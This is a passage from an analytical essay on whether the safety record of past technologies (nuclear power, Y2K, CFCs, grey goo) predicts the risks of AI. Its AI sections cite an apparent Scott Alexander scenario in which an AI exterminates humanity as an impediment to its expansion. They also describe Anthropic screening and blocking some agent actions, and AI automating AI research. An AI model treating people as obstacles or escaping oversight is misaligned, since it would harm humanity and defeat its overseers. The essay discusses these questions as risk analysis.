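Even if the alarm was false, the caution may not have been a mistake. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, signed the 1974 letter but came to regret it. Within a few years he was arguing that nobody had any evidence of danger and that the rules held up valuable research. Berg continued to defend the process, partly because it had earned the public's trust. Watson has a better case against the guidelines, which restricted work on tumour viruses for years, than against the moratorium, which lasted about seven months. If researchers use a short pause to arrange the tests,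 they can deal with a danger that nobody understands without losing much research time. Quiet Babylon points out that losing a bet doesn't show it was a bad bet, and the same is true of a precaution that turns out to be unnecessary.

### Nuclear power and the price of fear

Defenders of new technology cite nuclear power to show that excessive fear can kill. Coal smoke causes heart and lung disease, so every reactor that replaces a coal plant saves lives. Climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009. They assumed that people would otherwise have burned fossil fuels, mainly coal. The estimate would be lower if they had assumed more use of natural gas, which is cleaner.

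That figure measures the good done by reactors that utilities built. Measuring the harm done by fear requires knowing which reactors people closed or never built out of fear. Germany is a better test because its government ordered eight reactors to shut down within months of the 2011 Fukushima accident and set dates for closing the rest. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that the phase-out was causing about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly because power companies burned more coal.

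In the United States, the timing doesn't fit well with the claim that fear stopped nuclear power. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 but only two in 1978, and they never finished any that they ordered between those years. The country's most famous nuclear accident, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, didn't happen until March 1979, so it can't have caused the collapse in orders. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than utilities had forecast, borrowing was expensive and construction costs kept rising. Fear may still have contributed, because stricter safety rules were one reason for the rising costs.

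The danger from nuclear power was real. A reactor exploded at Chernobyl in 1986, and a group of UN agencies and governments later estimated that the radiation would eventually kill up to 4,000 of the most heavily exposed people. Some other estimates, which include people who received much smaller doses, are several times higher but still far below the estimated number of deaths from coal.

Comparing accidents also suggests that precautions made a large difference. About half the core of the Three Mile Island reactor melted, yet its containment building, a thick sealed shell, kept in nearly all the radioactive material. Chernobyl had no such shell. The 2011 earthquake and tsunami that wrecked Fukushima also struck the Onagawa plant, which was closer to the epicentre and had no meltdown. Fukushima's meltdowns happened because the sea flooded the equipment that powered the reactors' cooling.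 Onagawa's builders had put it nearly 15 metres above sea level, against about 10 metres for the worst-hit reactors at Fukushima. Kayyem credits Onagawa's staff with being ready to shut the plant down, but the reactors running at Fukushima shut down automatically too.

So nuclear power's good safety record is partly due to people who thought it was unsafe. The record is evidence about reactors built and run under strict supervision, and much weaker evidence about what would have happened without it. It also doesn't show that every rule was worthwhile. Japanese authorities attribute more than 2,000 deaths in Fukushima prefecture, many of them among frail elderly people, to the evacuation and other after-effects of the disaster. The radiation has killed few people, if any, so far.

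A fair account of precaution therefore has to include the deaths it causes as well as those it prevents. The 1976 swine flu campaign caused some deaths and, as Hansen and Tickner point out, also diverted resources from other serious health risks. Anyone proposing to restrict a technology should ask what people will use instead and how dangerous that is.

### If societies usually respond in time

An optimist can accept that people prevented many of these harms and still find the record reassuring. If societies usually notice dangers and deal with them, warnings about a new technology will usually be followed by a good outcome, whether or not the danger was real. This is close to Pitcher's view, and it makes the argument from past technologies much stronger, because the argument no longer depends on the warnings having been foolish.

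Whether disasters were prevented also affects what the optimist can recommend. Suppose 10 of every 100 warnings concern a real danger, and people avert nine of those ten disasters. Then 99 cases in 100 end well, and someone who counts only outcomes will put the risk at 1 per cent. That is the right figure for a new warning if people respond as they did before. If they take the good record as a reason not to respond, the risk is 10 per cent. The optimist can reasonably use the record to argue against despair, but not against taking precautions.

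Societies do not always respond in time. They acted decades late on leaded petrol, and nobody has a count of cases that would show whether that delay or the timely Y2K repair is more typical.

Y2K was also an unusually easy problem to solve. A post on the LessWrong forum, also titled *Y2K*, presents it as a model for AI safety and discusses why people managed it so much better than Covid-19. The deadline was fixed, programmers knew how to make the repair, and no new strain of the bug could appear afterwards. One commenter thought the decisive advantage was that anyone could change the date on a computer to see what would happen if they did nothing. Another pointed out that organisations had about three years to budget for the work, while governments had about three weeks to decide what to do about Covid.

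Other dangers need an ongoing response. Governments agreed in 1987 to limit CFCs, and later to phase them out. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one of them, CFC-11, had been rising again for several years, although official production had stopped. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, the authorities there cracked down, and emissions fell. The treaty had been in force for almost thirty years by then, and it still depended on people monitoring the air.

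## Does the record of past technologies apply to AI?

Past technologies are a guide to AI only if AI shares whatever made them turn out well. At the Munk Debate, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, argued that AI was unprecedented because it could design improved copies of itself. LeCun answered that people had made the same argument about computers fifty years earlier.

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that a machine better than people at designing machines would design even better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion". The age of this prediction doesn't necessarily mean it failed. The fear that train passengers would be unable to breathe was disproved when people rode at 50 kilometres an hour and breathed normally. Nobody had built the machine Good described, so the decades that followed couldn't show whether he was right.

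### AI that helps to build AI

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, now measures how much of its own research AI does. For August, it estimated that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development and collaborates on more than 90 per cent, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a September 2026 Reuters story on KSL. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

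*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026) reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, Claude investigated how staff carried them out, and a separate Claude model rated how automated each kind of task was. Claude leads a task, roughly, when it does most of the work from general instructions while people supervise. The share of work it led had been under 1 per cent in February.

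METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks investigating whether this work was speeding Anthropic up. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributed some 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance. But the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. METR also disclosed, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

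So self-improvement is no longer only speculation. LeCun could still reply that people have long used machines to build better machines. Machinists cut the parts for new lathes on older lathes, and engineers have designed computer chips on computers for decades. Progress could also slow again. Even if machines do all the work, progress will level off if the remaining problems get harder faster than AI gets better at solving them.

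The speed of AI development probably matters more to the argument from past technologies than AI's novelty does. Many technologies became safe because people noticed faults and corrected them, and engineers had decades to do this with trains and cars. If developers improve AI twice as fast, everyone else has half as long to find out what is wrong with each model. Societies might well cope with that, but they would find a tenfold speed-up much harder, and Anthropic's figures can't show whether one is coming.

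### Can a machine have goals?

Andreessen groups AI with earlier machines, so he calls the fear that it will decide to kill people a category error. This is a strong objection to the fear that AI will want to survive and get its way just as people do. People have those drives because evolution favoured ancestors who had them, and machines such as toasters didn't evolve that way. Pinker made a related argument in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, where he said that being clever at reaching goals doesn't give a machine any particular goal, so there is no reason to assume that an intelligent one will want power.

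Most people who fear AI don't think it needs to be alive or to hate anyone to be dangerous. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) opens with a scenario co-written by Scott Alexander, in which an AI exterminates humanity because people have become "too much of an impediment" to its expansion. Pinker doesn't find this credible, but the AI in the story needs only a task and a tendency to remove whatever is in the way. A chess program traps its opponent's king without being alive. Whether an AI system would ever treat people as obstacles depends on its training and on what it has access to, and a definition of life doesn't help much in assessing either.

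Andreessen also says that people control AI. That is largely true for now, but it takes some effort. KSL reports that Anthropic screened every action its AI agents took in August and blocked over 20,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. Many of these may have been ordinary mistakes, and blocking them is a sign that the controls work, but a technology like the toaster makes no decisions that need screening.

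He makes a stronger point when he asks what evidence would show the fear to be wrong, and how anyone would know that AI was becoming dangerous. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These measurements are a start, but people haven't agreed on which results would indicate danger or which would show that the fear was mistaken.

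### Can AI replace the new jobs too?

The claim that AI differs in kind could also weaken the argument on employment, where it is strongest. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* notes that AI threatens mental work more than physical work, but expects resistance to fail as it did against the power loom. A reader objected that print and looms extended human abilities, whereas AI replaces the thinking that skilled workers are paid for.

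That distinction is not entirely clear-cut, since "computer" was once a job title for people who did calculations by hand. In the a16z essay, Andreessen considers the extreme case in which machines take over all existing work. He expects the usual cycle of falling prices and new demand to continue, with new industries employing both people and AI. It is doubtful that these industries would employ people. New industries used to hire people because machines couldn't do the new jobs. If AI can do those too, extra demand won't necessarily create more jobs, so the good record on jobs is a guide only while people can still do some valuable work better or more cheaply than AI.

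### Earlier fears of the end of the world

In December 2024, Sarah Guo, the founder of a venture capital firm, dismissed fears of extinction from AI by saying that trains and electricity had also been "considered the end of the world at some point". A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, who is worried about AI, looked for evidence that people had feared this of trains and electricity and found none. Victorian doctors warned that the jolting of trains might drive passengers mad. New Yorkers demanded that electricity companies bury their wires after a lineman, John Feeks, died in the overhead wires in public view in 1889. Neither group seems to have feared human extinction.

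The same contributor looked at Y2K, nuclear power and the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop the collider because he thought it could create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, and physicists explained why it wouldn't. The contributor didn't find many experts who feared extinction in any of the five cases, whereas many AI researchers now fear it.

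This was an informal search of five famous cases by someone who expected the result, so it can't show that there has never been such a fear. Physicists took one seriously in 1942, when Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues did the calculations and concluded that it would not. No comparable calculation exists for AI, which makes the disagreement among experts harder to resolve but doesn't show that the pessimists are right.

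The political scientist John Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, offers better counterexamples to the claim that only cranks used to predict the end of civilisation. Between the world wars, a British prime minister declared that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, one of the most respected scholars of international relations, wrote that the world was heading for nuclear war and added, "I do not believe that anything can be done to prevent it." Both were eminent people discussing their own field.

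Morgenthau's certainty that nuclear war would come was plainly unjustified, but his alarm may have been reasonable. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1 per cent a year since 1979, the world would have had a 62 per cent chance of avoiding one until now. Many people also worked to prevent the war he expected, and Mueller quotes with approval a *New York Times* editorial arguing that society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to. At least some of Mueller's examples may therefore be cases in which people averted the harm.

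Mueller also complains that today's alarmists have learned to hedge. Someone who gives AI a 10 per cent chance of wiping out humanity within a decade can claim to have been 90 per cent right if everyone survives. The complaint is partly fair, because one outcome can hardly test a 10 per cent forecast. The remedy is to ask the same forecasters for many shorter-term predictions and score those.

The fear of "grey goo" is perhaps the closest parallel to fears about AI. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler warned that microscopic machines able to copy themselves might escape and consume the living world. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, repeated the warning in 2000, and campaigners soon proposed putting the technology under a single international programme. Like AI pessimists, they feared a runaway process that could begin with a single accident. Nobody built the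 machines, because doing so proved far harder than expected. In 2004 Drexler argued that manufacturing at that scale would not require self-copying machines.

The grey goo scare shows that technically informed people can persuade themselves to fear something they cannot build, but not what would have happened if they had built it. Grey goo did no harm mainly because nobody could make it. That reason is less reassuring about AI, because AI researchers have built the systems they once only imagined much more quickly than nanotechnologists have.

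### Which past cases to count

Defenders of the argument usually compare AI to other inventions, while Mueller compares warnings about AI to earlier prophecies of doom. People who fear AI prefer to compare it to nuclear weapons or to the arrival of a more intelligent species. Each comparison suggests a different level of risk, and each side can pick a reference class that suits it.

The Victorian logician John Venn showed why counting past cases can't settle whether their record applies to a new one. Suppose living in Madeira harms nine in ten English people but helps nine in ten people with tuberculosis. An Englishman with tuberculosis belongs to both groups, so the two statistics support opposite conclusions about whether he should go. A doctor would want to know why the climate helps or harms people, and whether those reasons apply to this patient.

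*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, groups AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world but took time to do it, and objects to treating AI as a separate species. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) develop this position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the idea that it might automate AI research, but they argue that the speed at which people and organisations change will limit its effects on society. For example, an AI might discover a drug in a week, but the clinical trials would still take years.

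They also doubt that AI can yet do research unaided. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test of reproducing the results of published papers, on which AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and which they had mastered fifteen months later. Yet when Kapoor and colleagues had leading AI agents do open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers. They see a growing gap between tasks a computer can check and tasks it can't.

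Kapoor and colleagues explain why part of the record should carry over to AI, which a list of old panics does not do. Their argument is most convincing about benefits and jobs, because AI can affect these only after institutions such as hospitals and employers adopt it. It is weaker on deliberate attacks, because someone can use AI to make a weapon without any institution adopting it. They seem to recognise this, since they call for much more work on making society resilient.

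Someone who can't decide between reference classes can average their risks, weighting each class by how likely it is to fit AI. Suppose a reader thinks AI is twice as likely to belong with technologies that carry a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe as with those that carry a 20 per cent risk. The combined estimate is about 7 per cent, nearly all of it from the less likely class. So the risk can be worrying even if ordinary inventions are the better comparison.

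Better data would also help. Another contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum proposed paying researchers up to $20,000 to compile past claims that a technology would cause catastrophe. The researchers would record whether several people building the technology had believed it was dangerous, and whether the claims could have survived scrutiny at the time. Nobody appears to have published such a dataset. Mazur's study of 31 health warnings is the closest, but health scares are a poor guide to fears of extinction.

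A record of past warnings would be more useful if it also included what each person stood to gain. In the 1880s, Thomas Edison campaigned against alternating current as dangerous while selling the competing system, direct current. AI companies warn about their own products, which seems to count in favour of their sincerity, although Andreessen would reply that regulation can protect established companies from new rivals.

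### A record that only survivors can read

Even a complete dataset would contain no case of human extinction, but this is less informative than it seems. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey balls bring both benefits and harms. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have drawn many balls without finding a black one, but they don't know what is left in the urn, and they can't undo an invention.

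Suppose humanity has developed 100 technologies, which we treat as comparable, independent trials. If each carried a risk *p* of ending civilisation, the probability of surviving all 100 would be (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. At a risk of 3 per cent, that is just under 5 per cent. So the clean record rules out, at the 95 per cent confidence level, a risk much above 3 per cent per technology. It doesn't rule out a risk of 1 per cent, which would produce a clean record 37 per cent of the time.

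Even this bound assumes that all 100 technologies could have ended civilisation, but most inventions, such as the stapler, never could have. If only five of the 100 had been capable of it, surviving those five would rule out only risks above about 45 per cent per technology.

The calculation also assumes that somebody would have been around to record a failure. This is where an observation selection effect comes in, meaning a bias that arises because only some outcomes leave anyone alive to record them. The astronomer Milan Ćirković set out a simple model of it in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007). Suppose a natural catastrophe has probability *P*, and that observers exist afterwards with probability *Q*. If they are certain to exist when there is no catastrophe, the share of observers who find one in their past is

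*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*).

With *P* at 20 per cent and *Q* at 10 per cent, that is about 2.4 per cent. Observers who took their history at face value would therefore underestimate the danger by a factor of eight. The error is greater for deadlier catastrophes. Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom called this the "anthropic shadow" in 2010, and applied it to dangers such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes.

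Occasionally there is a way around the problem. In 2005 Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark examined fears that particle accelerators might destroy the Earth. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* explains why the planet's survival so far is poor evidence of safety, and uses the planet's age instead. If natural catastrophes often destroyed planets, most observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed fairly late, so Bostrom and Tegmark concluded that such catastrophes happen less than once in a billion years. Nobody has a similar check for human inventions.

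Some philosophers, including Teruji Thomas in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), deny that the anthropic shadow biases estimates of risk in the way that survivorship bias does. One reason to agree is that survival is itself evidence. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who survives a firing squad of fifty marksmen. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, but he would still be right to suspect that the marksmen had meant to miss. Similarly, humanity was more likely to survive its inventions if they were safe, so its survival should make people somewhat more confident that they were.

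The 3 per cent bound holds if Thomas is right, but it is too low if the anthropic shadow is as strong as its defenders think. Either way, the absence of past extinctions does not show that the next powerful technology is safe.

However, the selection effect hides only disasters that leave nobody to describe them. People would certainly have noticed a technological accident that killed a tenth of humanity, and there hasn't been one. Suppose disasters on that scale were ten times as likely as extinction. A record of a hundred comparable technologies with no such disaster would then limit the risk of one to about 3 per cent per technology, and the risk of extinction to about 0.3 per cent. This reasoning fails for a technology that would cause no smaller disaster before extinction, as some people fear is true of AI. But the selection effect gives no reason to think the risk is high, since people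 would also have a clean record if past technologies had carried no risk of extinction.
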